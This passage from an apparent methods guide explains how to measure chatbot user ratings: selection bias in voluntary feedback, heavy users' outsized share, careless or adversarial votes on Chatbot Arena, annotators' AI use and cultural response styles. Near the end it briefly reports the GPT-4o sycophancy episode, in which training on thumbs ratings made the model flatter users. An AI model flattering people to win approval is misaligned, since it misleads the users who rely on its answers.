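The most direct way to test whether extreme experiences are over-reported is to ask a random sample of users about a randomly chosen response and compare their answers with the voluntary ratings. The developer should draw the sample from every response that users could have rated, including those nobody rated. Drawing responses at random gives each response equal weight, while drawing users first and then one response from each gives each user equal weight. The right choice depends on the target population, and the voluntary ratings need the same weighting before the comparison.

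The software should select the response before anyone knows how the user reacted to it. Otherwise the sample could miss users who leave after a bad answer. For the same reason, it's better to ask immediately than to email the next day. A developer who asks later should show the conversation again, much as Marlin and colleagues offered clips of the songs. The question and buttons should match those used for voluntary feedback, so that a difference in wording can't explain a difference in ratings.

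A random sample of requests is not yet a random sample of answers, because people can ignore a request just as they ignore a button. Suppose the developer sends 1,000 requests and 80% of the answers are positive. The last two columns show how far the silent users could move the result:

| Answers received | Positive | If all silent users were dissatisfied | If all silent users were satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
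| 50 | 40 | 4% | 99% |
| 600 | 480 | 48% | 88% |
| 900 | 720 | 72% | 82% |

The truth will usually lie well inside these worst-case bounds. But with only 50 answers out of 1,000, the developer would still have nearly the same problem as before, so much of the effort should go into raising the answer rate.

Reminders and small payments can help test whether extreme experiences are over-reported, because they draw reviews from customers who hadn't left one unprompted. Schoenmueller and colleagues worked with yourXpert, a German service platform, which reminded customers to leave a review after two days and offered €5 to those who still hadn't done so after two weeks. One-star and five-star ratings made up 90.4% of the reviews that arrived before any reminder, 83.5% of those after the first reminder and 79.9% of those after the offer of money. This decline is what we would expect if customers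 with moderate experiences are less likely to leave a review unprompted, although the money or the delay may also have affected what people wrote. A chatbot developer can also compare satisfaction across successive waves of answers. If it changes from one wave to the next, the people who never answer probably differ as well.

Other studies of retailers also found that asking customers for reviews broadens the sample. *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* (2017) analysed reviews from four online retailers and found that emailed requests to a random sample of verified buyers brought in a new group of reviewers and made the reviews more representative. Karaman's *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (2020) found that such requests reduce the over-representation of extreme reviews.

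Requested ratings may also be more informative. When Schoenmueller and colleagues paid 146 people to rate popular songs, their average ratings explained about 17% of the variation in the songs' sales ranks on Amazon, while Amazon's own average ratings explained 0.4%. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 39 songs, and the paid raters may already have known which songs were hits.

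Once the answers are in, the developer can estimate the selection ratio, r, by dividing odds(q) by odds(p). If 80% of 600 requested ratings are positive, against 50% of a large number of voluntary ones, r is about 4. The plausible range is roughly 3.3 to 5 from random sampling error alone, without allowing for the 400 people who did not answer. The developer could use r to weight the voluntary ratings, but should calculate it separately for each major type of task and repeat the test after a new model or a redesign.

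Selection may not explain the whole gap. Bondi and Rossi, in *Online Reviews*, treat the decision to write a review as one of several influences on ratings, alongside expectations, context and deliberate manipulation. For example, being asked for a rating could make users more polite. Marlin and colleagues' check on repeated songs can help here, because some users will be asked to rate a response they have already rated, and the developer can see whether their two answers agree. If they don't, the request has changed how people answer, and the formula will wrongly count that change as selection.

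## Checking how much of the feedback comes from heavy users

A *heavy user* is someone who sends far more messages, or gives far more ratings, than the median user. A few heavy users can supply much of a product's feedback, and the total number of ratings doesn't show whether they have. If they judge responses differently from everyone else, they will pull the approval rate towards their own. A developer can use the pseudonymous user IDs in the log to check how much of the feedback comes from heavy users.

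### Measuring concentration

A hypothetical product has ratings from 1,050 people. Fifty of them gave 100 ratings each, and 60% of those ratings were positive. The other 1,000 gave five ratings each, and 80% of those ratings were positive. Each group therefore supplied 5,000 ratings.

To measure how concentrated the feedback is, the developer counts each user's ratings, sorts the users from most to least active and calculates the share of all ratings that came from the top 1% and the top 10%. Here the top 1% (about 10 people) gave 10% of the ratings, and the top 10% (105 people) gave 53%. If everyone had been equally active, the shares would have been 1% and 10%.

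High shares mean that heavy users could distort the result, but they do so only if they rate differently. The developer can find out by calculating the average in two ways:

Per rating: (3,000 + 4,000) ÷ 10,000 = 70%

Per user: (50 × 60% + 1,000 × 80%) ÷ 1,050 = 79%

Fewer than 5% of the raters account for the whole nine-point gap.

Concentration also makes the average per rating less precise, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, each user's ratings would all be alike, and a hundredth rating from the same person would add nothing to the first. The ratings would then carry only as much information as this number of equally active users:

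(sum of the users' counts)² ÷ (sum of their squared counts)

= 10,000² ÷ (50 × 100² + 1,000 × 5²) ≈ 190

The usual margin of error around the 70% would be about 6.5 points either way, compared with 0.9 points for 10,000 independent ratings.

Real ratings fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same user, N ratings carry as much information as N ÷ [1 + ρ(m − 1)] independent ones, where m is the sum of the squared number of ratings per user divided by the total number of ratings. In this example, m is 52.5, so even a weak correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 10,000 ratings to the equivalent of about 1,600 independent ones.

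### Concentration in published data

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, then pick the better one, call a tie or reject both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million of its votes from 2023 and 2024, all on pairs of models with fixed versions. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes.

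This concentration made little difference to their main result. To see whether people had become stricter, they measured how the share of votes rejecting both answers changed for the same pairs of models. It rose by 1.71 percentage points a month with everyone included, and by 1.65 points without the most active 1%.

A small group of heavy users greatly raised fiction's share of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection from people who used free chatbots built on OpenAI's models and agreed to share their logs. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, classified about 573,000 of the English conversations and found that 34% involved fiction. Just 2% of the people who asked for fiction were responsible for more than 80% of those conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%. A developer who trained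 a model on a random sample of the conversations would get more than a quarter of the data from that 2%.

Heavy users may also skew companies' own figures. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a public page on how people use ChatGPT, mostly gives shares of messages. Those shares could be quite different if OpenAI counted people instead.

Summary statistics can also be misleading. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a site where about 8,100 people cast about 123,000 votes on computer-generated 3D objects. The median user cast 8 votes, the mean was 15.2, and 3.7% of users cast more than 50. The paper interprets this as broad engagement, with no dominant group of "super voters". But given these numbers, the top 3.7% could have cast anywhere from about 12% to about 65% of the votes. Finding their actual share would require adding up their votes.

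Chatbot Arena and WildChat both identify users by scrambled internet addresses. Someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted as two users, and an office may be counted as one, so heavy users' true share of the feedback could be higher or lower than it appears. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which compares WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, treats WildChat's user-level results with caution for this reason. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million apparent users had only one conversation, but some of them may have been regular users returning from a new address.

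None of these figures comes from thumbs ratings in an ordinary product. They show that a small group of users can dominate the feedback, but a developer should calculate the figure from the product's own log rather than assume Chatbot Arena's 22% applies.

### Whether attached users rate more

Some heavy users are emotionally attached to the chatbot, which could affect how often they give ratings and what they reward. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines a log analysis, a survey and a randomised trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied such users.

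For the log analysis, the researchers ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to find *affective cues*, such as signs of loneliness, affection or dependence. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who were among the mode's 1,000 most active users on at least one day. These cues appeared more often in power users' conversations, and some appeared more than twice as often.

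The cues were also concentrated among a small share of the power users. In a group of about 6,000, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

The survey drew 4,076 voluntary responses and found only small differences between the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group saw it as a friend.

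In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice personalities, and to different kinds of conversation, for 28 days. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. Participants who spent the most time with ChatGPT tended to socialise less and depend more on it emotionally by the end. The researchers required at least five minutes of use a day but did not otherwise control how long people used it, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused these changes. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more.

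This is good evidence that a small group of users talks to ChatGPT a great deal and in an unusually emotional way. It doesn't show that they rate more, because the researchers measured conversations, time and well-being, and a person can send thousands of messages without rating any of the replies.

The number of ratings someone gives is the number of responses they see multiplied by the share they rate. Suppose a heavy user sees 2,000 responses a month and a typical user sees 40. If both rate one response in 200, the heavy user gives 10 ratings a month and the typical user gives one every five months. The heavy user supplies 50 times as many ratings, even though both are equally likely to rate any given response. If the heavy user rated one response in 50 instead, they would supply 200 times as many.

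The distinction matters when choosing whether the target population is users or messages. If heavy users only see more responses, their share of the ratings matches their share of the messages, so they are overrepresented relative to their share of users but not their share of messages. If they also rate a larger share of the responses they see, they are overrepresented relative to both. The 2023 survey of ChatGPT users couldn't distinguish these cases, but measuring the share of responses that light, medium and heavy users each rate can.

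### The protests over GPT-4o

The campaign to save GPT-4o, a model some ChatGPT users had come to love, shows why complaints should be counted separately from the people who make them. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after protests. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

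In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten posts each. Counting each post as a separate person would therefore overestimate the number of protesters almost tenfold.

But ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to Phang and colleagues. If OpenAI's 0.1% was a share of a group that size, about 400,000 people were choosing GPT-4o each day, more than 60 times the number of accounts that posted. Most of them would not have complained publicly under that hashtag.

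The 0.1% figure also understates demand for the model. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select a model. If 5% of users were paying (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. A daily figure misses people who used GPT-4o once a week. It also measures use several months after GPT-5 had become the default, not how many people preferred the older model.

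The same counting problem affects the protest's demands. Wu found that 46% of posts making a specific demand called for OpenAI to be more accountable and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. These are shares of posts, so an account with 200 such posts counts 200 times. Finding the share of protesters who wanted each thing would require counting each account once. Even those results would not represent all GPT-4o users, as Wu acknowledges, because the people who posted had chosen to join a campaign.

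### What heavy users know

OpenAI says that feedback from a subset of its paying users shaped the personality of its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. One good reason to listen to such a group is that people who use a model more are more likely to have met its rare faults. If a fault affects one response in 1,000, someone who has seen 2,000 responses has an 86% chance of having met it, compared with 2% for someone who has seen 20.

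Heavy users may also be the first to notice when a new version breaks something. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes GPT-4o users who had spent a lot of time learning its quirks, refining their prompts and building work processes around its output. They could probably explain in detail what had stopped working, while a casual user would probably notice little.

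The same investment makes heavy users less typical, though. A prompt tuned to one model's quirks may fail on a better model, and the user's thumbs down will then partly reflect the trouble of switching, which someone who has just signed up doesn't face.

Experience may also raise people's standards. On Chatbot Arena, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month. Chen and colleagues also found that the same voters became stricter over time, even though the models hadn't changed. If a product keeps its regulars, its approval rate could therefore fall even if the product doesn't get any worse. Comparisons seem less affected by this problem. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

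A developer looking for faults should read heavy users' comments closely. But to estimate how many users are satisfied, the developer should count each person once, because averaging over messages gives more weight to heavy users, such as the letting agency employee who sent 80 of the 100 messages.

### Caps and per-user averages

A *cap* limits how many ratings from any one user enter the data. The table shows the effect of different caps on the 10,000 ratings in the first example. For the last column, we again assume that each user's ratings are all alike.

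| Limit per user | Ratings kept | Positive | Equivalent number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 70% | 190 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 77% | 800 |
| 10 | 5,500 | 78% | 1,008 |
| 5 | 5,250 | 79% | 1,050 |

Even a generous cap on ratings per user removes most of the distortion. The developer should choose at random which of a user's ratings to keep, because keeping the first 20 would overrepresent people's early days with the product, and perhaps an older model.

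*Per-user averaging* uses every rating. The developer calculates the share of positive ratings for each user, then averages those shares. This adds some noise, because a user with a single rating counts as either 0% or 100% and has the same weight as a user with 100 ratings. If one user's ratings were no more alike than ratings by different users, the per-user average in the example would be about as precise as 5,500 independent ratings instead of 10,000. That loss of precision is modest compared with the gain if each user's ratings are all alike, in which case per-user averaging raises the equivalent number of users from 190 to 1,050.

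*Trimming* is harsher because it drops extreme cases altogether. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) applied it to conversation lengths on the chatbot app Chai, where half of the conversations had ten messages or fewer but one in 1,000 had more than 5,000. A few enormous conversations could shift the average, so the researchers included only conversations of up to 100 messages. If the developer in the example trimmed the 50 heavy users, approval would be 80%, and those users' views would not count at all. Trimming is easier to justify for traffic that doesn't come from people having conversations. For instance, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* leaves out WildChat's data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of its non-conversational activity.

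A cap and a per-user average both cover only people who have rated something, so neither gives every user of the product equal weight. Heavy users are more likely to have rated something because they see more responses. The developer can correct for this by giving more weight to raters from the less active groups, just as survey weights can correct for age or country.

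## Checking how much care went into each answer

Counting every user equally doesn't help if some of their clicks don't reflect an opinion. A user who wants to get back to work can dismiss a comparison prompt by clicking whichever response is on the left, and the log will record a preference. Annotators who earn more by working faster have a similar incentive to rush. Carelessness differs from lack of expertise, because careless people may be able to judge the responses well.

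### Why people take shortcuts

Survey researchers call this *satisficing*, which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of the best answer one could give. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, proposed that people do this when a good answer would take a lot of mental work. They may think about the question only briefly or not at all. In his account, satisficing is more likely when the task is hard, when the person finds such tasks difficult and when they have little motivation to do them well.

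A comparison prompt can do badly on all three counts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to contest a parking fine and gets two 300-word answers with a request to pick the better one. The task is hard because she has to read 600 words and decide whether a clearer explanation of the deadline outweighs a missing template letter. She knows her own situation but may know little about parking law. She also came to contest a fine, and careful grading does nothing to help her with that. She has several easy ways out:

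- choose the first response if it looks acceptable, without reading the second
- choose the longer one, because it looks more thorough
- choose the one with neater headings and bullet points
- click at random
- skip the question

Survey research gives some reason to expect this. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that labelling is much like answering a survey. They cite eye-tracking studies in which people didn't read all the options in a list, and other studies that found more shortcuts in longer surveys. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two likely results in its table of common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent answers that are wrong.

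Visitors to Chatbot Arena may take more care, since they go there to compare models. But as Chen and colleagues explain, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a curious visitor has a reason to vote without reading much. An undecided visitor can still call a tie or reject both answers instead of guessing.

### What careless votes do to a comparison

Suppose 70% of users truly prefer response A to response B, but 30% of votes are random. The random votes split evenly, so A's share is

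0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%

Leaderboards often express such results in Elo points. The gap between two models is 400 × log₁₀(share ÷ (1 − share)), so when random votes lower A's share from 70% to 64%, its lead falls from 147 points to 100, a loss of about a third.

The random votes haven't changed the winner, though, and a developer who knew how many there were could recover the original 70% by calculating (64% − 15%) ÷ 0.7. They mainly reduce precision. A's lead over an even split has fallen from 20 percentage points to 14, so the developer needs about twice as many votes to be equally sure of it.

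A shortcut that many people share does more harm. The next table keeps the same true preference and changes only what the careless 30% do.

| Careless voters' habit | A's share | Elo gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Click at random | 64% | 100 |
| Choose the first response, with the order randomised | 64% | 100 |
| Choose the longer response, when A is longer | 79% | 230 |
| Choose the longer response, when A is shorter | 49% | −7 |

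In the last row, A loses even though 70% of users prefer it. As with the ChatGPT trainers' preference for longer answers, collecting more votes wouldn't remove the error. If users tend to choose the first response, randomising the order turns that habit into noise that favours neither model, but a developer can't randomise which response is longer without changing the responses. If one model usually writes longer responses, it will gain from the error in almost every comparison.

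### How few votes can change a ranking

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much bad votes could move models on a leaderboard. They took about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, treated them as the truth and replaced some with random ones, to imitate *apathetic* voters. They then recalculated the ranks of three of the 64 models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
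|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. Random votes could change these ranks, even though they didn't change the winner in the earlier calculation, because many models on a leaderboard have nearly equal scores, while that calculation involved two models with a large gap between them. The three test models together also appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so chance could easily shift their scores. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which looks more like chance than a consistent effect in one direction. The simulation is good evidence that small differences in rank mean little. It doesn't show how many real voters are apathetic, and Zhao and colleagues knew of no study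 that had measured this.

*Adversarial* voters want a particular model to win. Zhao and colleagues assumed that a developer would use its own model's word probabilities to check whether the model was likely to have written an anonymous answer. Their simple version of this test recognised the three models' answers at least 91% of the time. When they gave the target model 10% adversarial votes, each of the three rose at least four places. They also got 100 automated votes past the live site's bot checks, and made them all ties to avoid distorting the results.

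*Arbitrary* votes come from people who are trying their best on questions where no answer is clearly better. To study such votes, Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates with an interest in language models, gave them unlimited time and asked them to rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students rated aspects such as organisation and reasoning separately. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

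A developer can't find careless voters just by looking for people who disagree with everyone else. If opinion is split 70 to 30, two careful voters will agree on 58% of comparisons (0.7² + 0.3²), while a careful voter and a random clicker will agree on 50%. Reliably distinguishing the careful voter from the random clicker would take hundreds of shared comparisons. Two people who always choose the longer response will agree every time, so a filter based on agreement could keep them and discard careful people with minority tastes.

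Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each person ranks whole models, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. This requires many votes from each person, and few casual users will cast that many. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) credits Chatbot Arena with substantial security efforts, including limits on votes per internet address, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such measures mostly stop bots, so a bored human can still vote carelessly.

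Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change a leaderboard's top model. Checking every possible set of votes would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both removed votes, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

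This result is better evidence that a narrow lead means little than that the voters were careless. In the same test on basketball results, Huang and colleagues could change the top NBA team by removing 17 of 109,892 games, and nobody thinks those games were scored carelessly. Rankings are fragile when the top two are close, whatever the quality of the data. The two votes were also the ones whose removal would most affect the ranking, and removing two at random would almost never change it.

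The ranking on MT-bench, a smaller benchmark, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's expert annotators and carefully designed questions may explain this. Both could help, but MT-bench compares only six models, so close contests at the top are less likely. The ranking was also fairly robust when a language model judged the answers, so it is hard to credit the experts alone.

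### Shortcuts in paid work

Paying annotators may not give them a reason to answer carefully. Suppose a project pays 30 cents per comparison. An annotator who spends 90 seconds on each earns $12 an hour, and one who spends 30 seconds earns $36. Unless someone checks the work, paying per comparison rewards annotators for putting in less effort. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) aimed to pay $12 an hour and raised the payment when the task took longer than estimated. This protects careful workers from low pay, though a fast worker still earns more per hour.

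In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers because of inattention and poor annotations, but still had to pay them. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93, more than the $69 they paid local students.

Annotators can also ask a chatbot for the answer. This is a particularly awkward shortcut because many annotators may consult the same few models, whose preferences then enter the data as a shared error. Recent estimates of how often it happens vary enormously:

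| Source | Platform | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | AI help in 1% of submissions |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | Suspected AI help from under 10% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Suspected AI help from over 80% of participants |

The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers by time to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but most did so rarely. The top 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and leaving them out would reduce the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't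 see. But all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, which may make them more likely than other workers to use it on studies.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 participants about drones in the summer of 2025. They had to infer AI use from signs such as pasted text, and counted anyone who seemed to have used a model for at least one written answer. Written answers probably invite more help than multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the difference between the two Prolific figures. Both platforms' participants took the same survey, so its design can't explain the large gap between them. A developer should therefore ask where a vendor recruits before relying on any general estimate.

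Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, but Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had received a payment decision in studies whose instructions clearly banned AI, so workers had little to fear from being caught. All these figures come from online research studies. The contractors who label data for AI companies may work under closer supervision, or under more pressure to be fast.

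### Checks that people don't notice

Software can record how long a comparison was on screen before the vote. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word responses, so a user who votes after five seconds can't have read both in full. The vote may still be good, because one response might begin with an obvious mistake. Fast votes are a reason for suspicion, but deleting them all would remove votes from quick readers and votes on easy questions. Slow votes aren't necessarily careful, since the user may have left the screen. Annotators who know about a minimum time can wait for it to pass.

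Voting speed is more informative when combined with which response the person chose. If people who vote within ten seconds pick the longer response 75% of the time, and slower voters do so 55% of the time, many of the fast voters may be judging by length. The developer should compare votes on similar tasks, because longer responses may really be better for some tasks.

Randomising the order of the two responses is easy and lets researchers estimate how many people choose by position. Careful voters should pick the left-hand response half the time. If a fraction f of voters always picks the left, the left-hand response's total share will be 50% + f ÷ 2. A share of 56% therefore suggests that about 12% of voters choose this way, though the calculation doesn't identify which votes are theirs.

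The order of tasks also matters for annotators. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to flag offensive tweets that appeared later in the sequence. Fatigue is one possible explanation, though the experiment couldn't test it. Randomizing the order for each annotator at least prevents the same tweets from always coming last.

### Checks that cost people time

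A project can show an annotator the same pair of responses twice, well apart and with the positions swapped. Someone with a settled opinion will choose the same response both times. Someone who clicks at random will do so half the time, and someone who always picks the left will never do so. But someone who always picks the longer response will also pass this check.

Careful annotators can also give inconsistent answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no firm opinion about a question of values until someone asks. They found that annotators' inconsistencies tended to go in particular directions rather than being random. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, because some of the excluded annotators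 may have wavered because the cases were difficult.

Attention questions come in two main forms. An *instructed-response item* tells people which option to choose, for example "choose yellow below". A *known-answer item* looks like ordinary work but has an answer the project already knows. Eckman and colleagues had not seen instructed-response items in labelling tasks, but known-answer items are common there. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four examples on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. To catch people who judge by length or appearance, a project would also need pairs in which the short, plain response is clearly better.

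These questions are a weaker defence against AI. Xu and Malkin point out that language models can answer typical attention checks, perhaps better than people can. Some checks are harder for AI. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video test, compared with 17% of AI agents. Such a test helps catch a program that completes the whole task, but not a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot which response to prefer.

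Asking annotators for a written reason may make them think harder, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. It also gives a project keystrokes and pasted text to examine, though it may tempt more annotators to use a chatbot. Blocking copy and paste might discourage this, but Xu and Malkin found that it reduced data quality on Mechanical Turk.

Most of these checks would be a bad idea in a live product. Users would wonder why they were being shown a pair of responses they had just compared. A known-answer item would mean deliberately showing a bad response to someone who needs a good one. Requiring an explanation would drive away people with little time. Even a polite request to slow down might make users leave. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that such messages slow survey respondents without making them quit, but those people had agreed to take a survey, unlike the user with the parking fine.

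A skip button is the exception, because it makes a comparison prompt less annoying. Without one, people with no preference have to guess or leave, and a guess replaces nonresponse with measurement error that the developer can't see. Skips do change who answers, so the developer should log them along with the task and the length of the responses. Abuse of the option by paid annotators is less of a concern. In an experiment cited by Eckman and colleagues, fewer than 3% of labelers used a "don't know" button, and offering it didn't change the overall distribution of labels.

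| Check | Live users | Paid annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Time on page | Unnoticed, but deleting fast votes changes whose votes count | Useful, though people can learn to wait |
| Swapped order | Unnoticed, and doesn't change who answers | Equally useful |
| Repeated items | Annoying, especially in the same session | Practical if the repeats are well apart |
| Attention questions | Annoying, and a planted bad answer could mislead | Common, but many are easy for AI |
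| Skip button | Less annoying than a forced choice, but changes who answers | Rarely used in one experiment |

Before deleting suspicious votes from either source, a developer should calculate the result with and without them. If A wins 64% of all votes and 70% of those that took at least 20 seconds, random clicking could explain the difference, but A could also be better on the kinds of questions that take longer to judge. Comparing fast and slow votes within the same type of task can help distinguish these explanations.

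## Comparing ratings across languages and cultures

Two careful people can hold the same opinion of a response and still rate it differently. One might click thumbs up for any answer that works, while the other does so only for answers that impress her. If such habits differ between language groups, a lower approval rate in one language doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot is worse in that language.

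### Response styles

A *response style* is a habit of using a rating scale in a particular way, regardless of the question. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas list eight in *Response Styles in Survey Research*. People with an *extreme* style favour the ends of the scale, people with a *middling* style favour the midpoint, and people with an *agreeing* style, or acquiescence, lean towards positive answers. So if two people both find an answer fairly good, one might give it five stars and the other three.

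Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, measured how much these habits differ between countries. About 5,200 high school students answered 57 questions, mostly about school and themselves, on seven-point scales.

| Students in | Midpoint answers | Answers at either end |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30% | 23% |
| Taiwan | 26% | 22% |
| Canada | 22% | 23% |
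| United States | 21% | 26% |

The widest gap is in midpoint answers, where Japan and the United States differ by about nine percentage points, or five questions out of 57. Students within Japan varied by more than that (a standard deviation of 7.5 questions), so nationality is a poor predictor of how any one person will answer.

To see whether these habits distorted comparisons of opinion, the researchers merged the seven points into negative, neutral and positive, and dropped the neutral answers. The Japanese and American averages differed significantly on 47 questions before the change and 47 after it. For Canada and the United States, the number fell from 27 to 16. Response style seems to matter little when two groups' opinions are far apart and more when they are close, although a coarser scale also makes small differences harder to detect.

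The two-category version resembles a thumbs rating, which is mildly reassuring. But merging categories can't remove the effect of habitual agreement, because someone who agrees out of habit still gives a positive rating.

The tendency to agree varies between countries. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarises her 2006 survey of 26 countries, in which Northern and Western Europeans were less inclined to agree than Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans. Japan had the lowest level of agreement and the most midpoint answers. Response styles can also vary within a country. In Malaysia, they differed significantly between Chinese and Malay respondents.

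The language of a question can also affect ratings. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites research in which English speakers put the strength of "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87, while the equivalent Japanese phrases scored 91 and 101. A Japanese user may therefore need a better answer before clicking a button labelled with the Japanese equivalent of "good". People may also choose the middle of the scale more often when they answer in a foreign language. Harzing suggested this as one reason why countries differ less when everyone completes a survey in English. A Finnish user could therefore rate a chatbot differently when writing in English than when writing in Finnish.

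### From survey scales to thumbs

It's unclear how much of this applies to thumbs ratings. They have no midpoint, so people who tend to pick the middle of a scale may not click at all, which would lower their group's response rate rather than its share of thumbs up. A tendency to agree might raise the share of thumbs up. Both are guesses, since none of these surveys asked people to rate a chatbot.

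Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that differences in response style between countries were not stable across question formats. According to *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles*, the kind of person most likely to agree also depends on the format, while extreme responding varies less. Japanese students' preference for the midpoint of a seven-point scale in 1995 is therefore not a good reason for a developer to adjust Japanese thumbs ratings.

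There is little direct evidence about chatbots. PRISM comes close because its participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, so it can't show how ratings differ between languages. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that their slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings would be. Hong and colleagues analysed logs from a single Chinese assistant, so their data can't be used to compare products or markets.

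### Three explanations for the same ratings

A hypothetical chatbot gives 100,000 responses in English and 100,000 in Finnish, and gets 1,000 ratings in each language. The ratings include 800 thumbs up in English and 600 in Finnish.

To keep things simple, suppose that the English figure is accurate: 80% of the English responses are satisfactory, and users rate 1% of them whether they are satisfied or not. At least three explanations fit the Finnish figure:

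| Explanation | Satisfactory responses in Finnish | How Finnish users rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is worse in Finnish | 60,000 | As English users do | 600 | 400 |
| Finnish users are stricter with the button | 80,000 | They rate 1% of responses, but give thumbs down in a quarter of their ratings of satisfactory ones | 600 | 400 |
| Different people choose to rate | 80,000 | Satisfied users rate 0.75% of responses, dissatisfied users 2% | 600 | 400 |

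The log is identical in all three cases, so more ratings would not help distinguish them. The cause could also be a mixture of these three cases. Voluntary ratings already leave three unknowns (the quality of the responses and the two rating rates), and comparing languages adds a fourth (how strictly people use the button).

Pooling the two languages makes the problem worse, because the developer then sees 70% approval overall and may not notice the gap. Weighting the ratings by country wouldn't help either, since weights change how much each group counts but not what its members mean by a thumbs up or down. The developer needs to know the cause of the gap, because only the first explanation calls for a better model in Finnish.

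### How a language can come to predict disapproval

The gap does more damage if the developer trains on these ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI confirmed that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on such ratings from ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI post quoted in Willison (2025).

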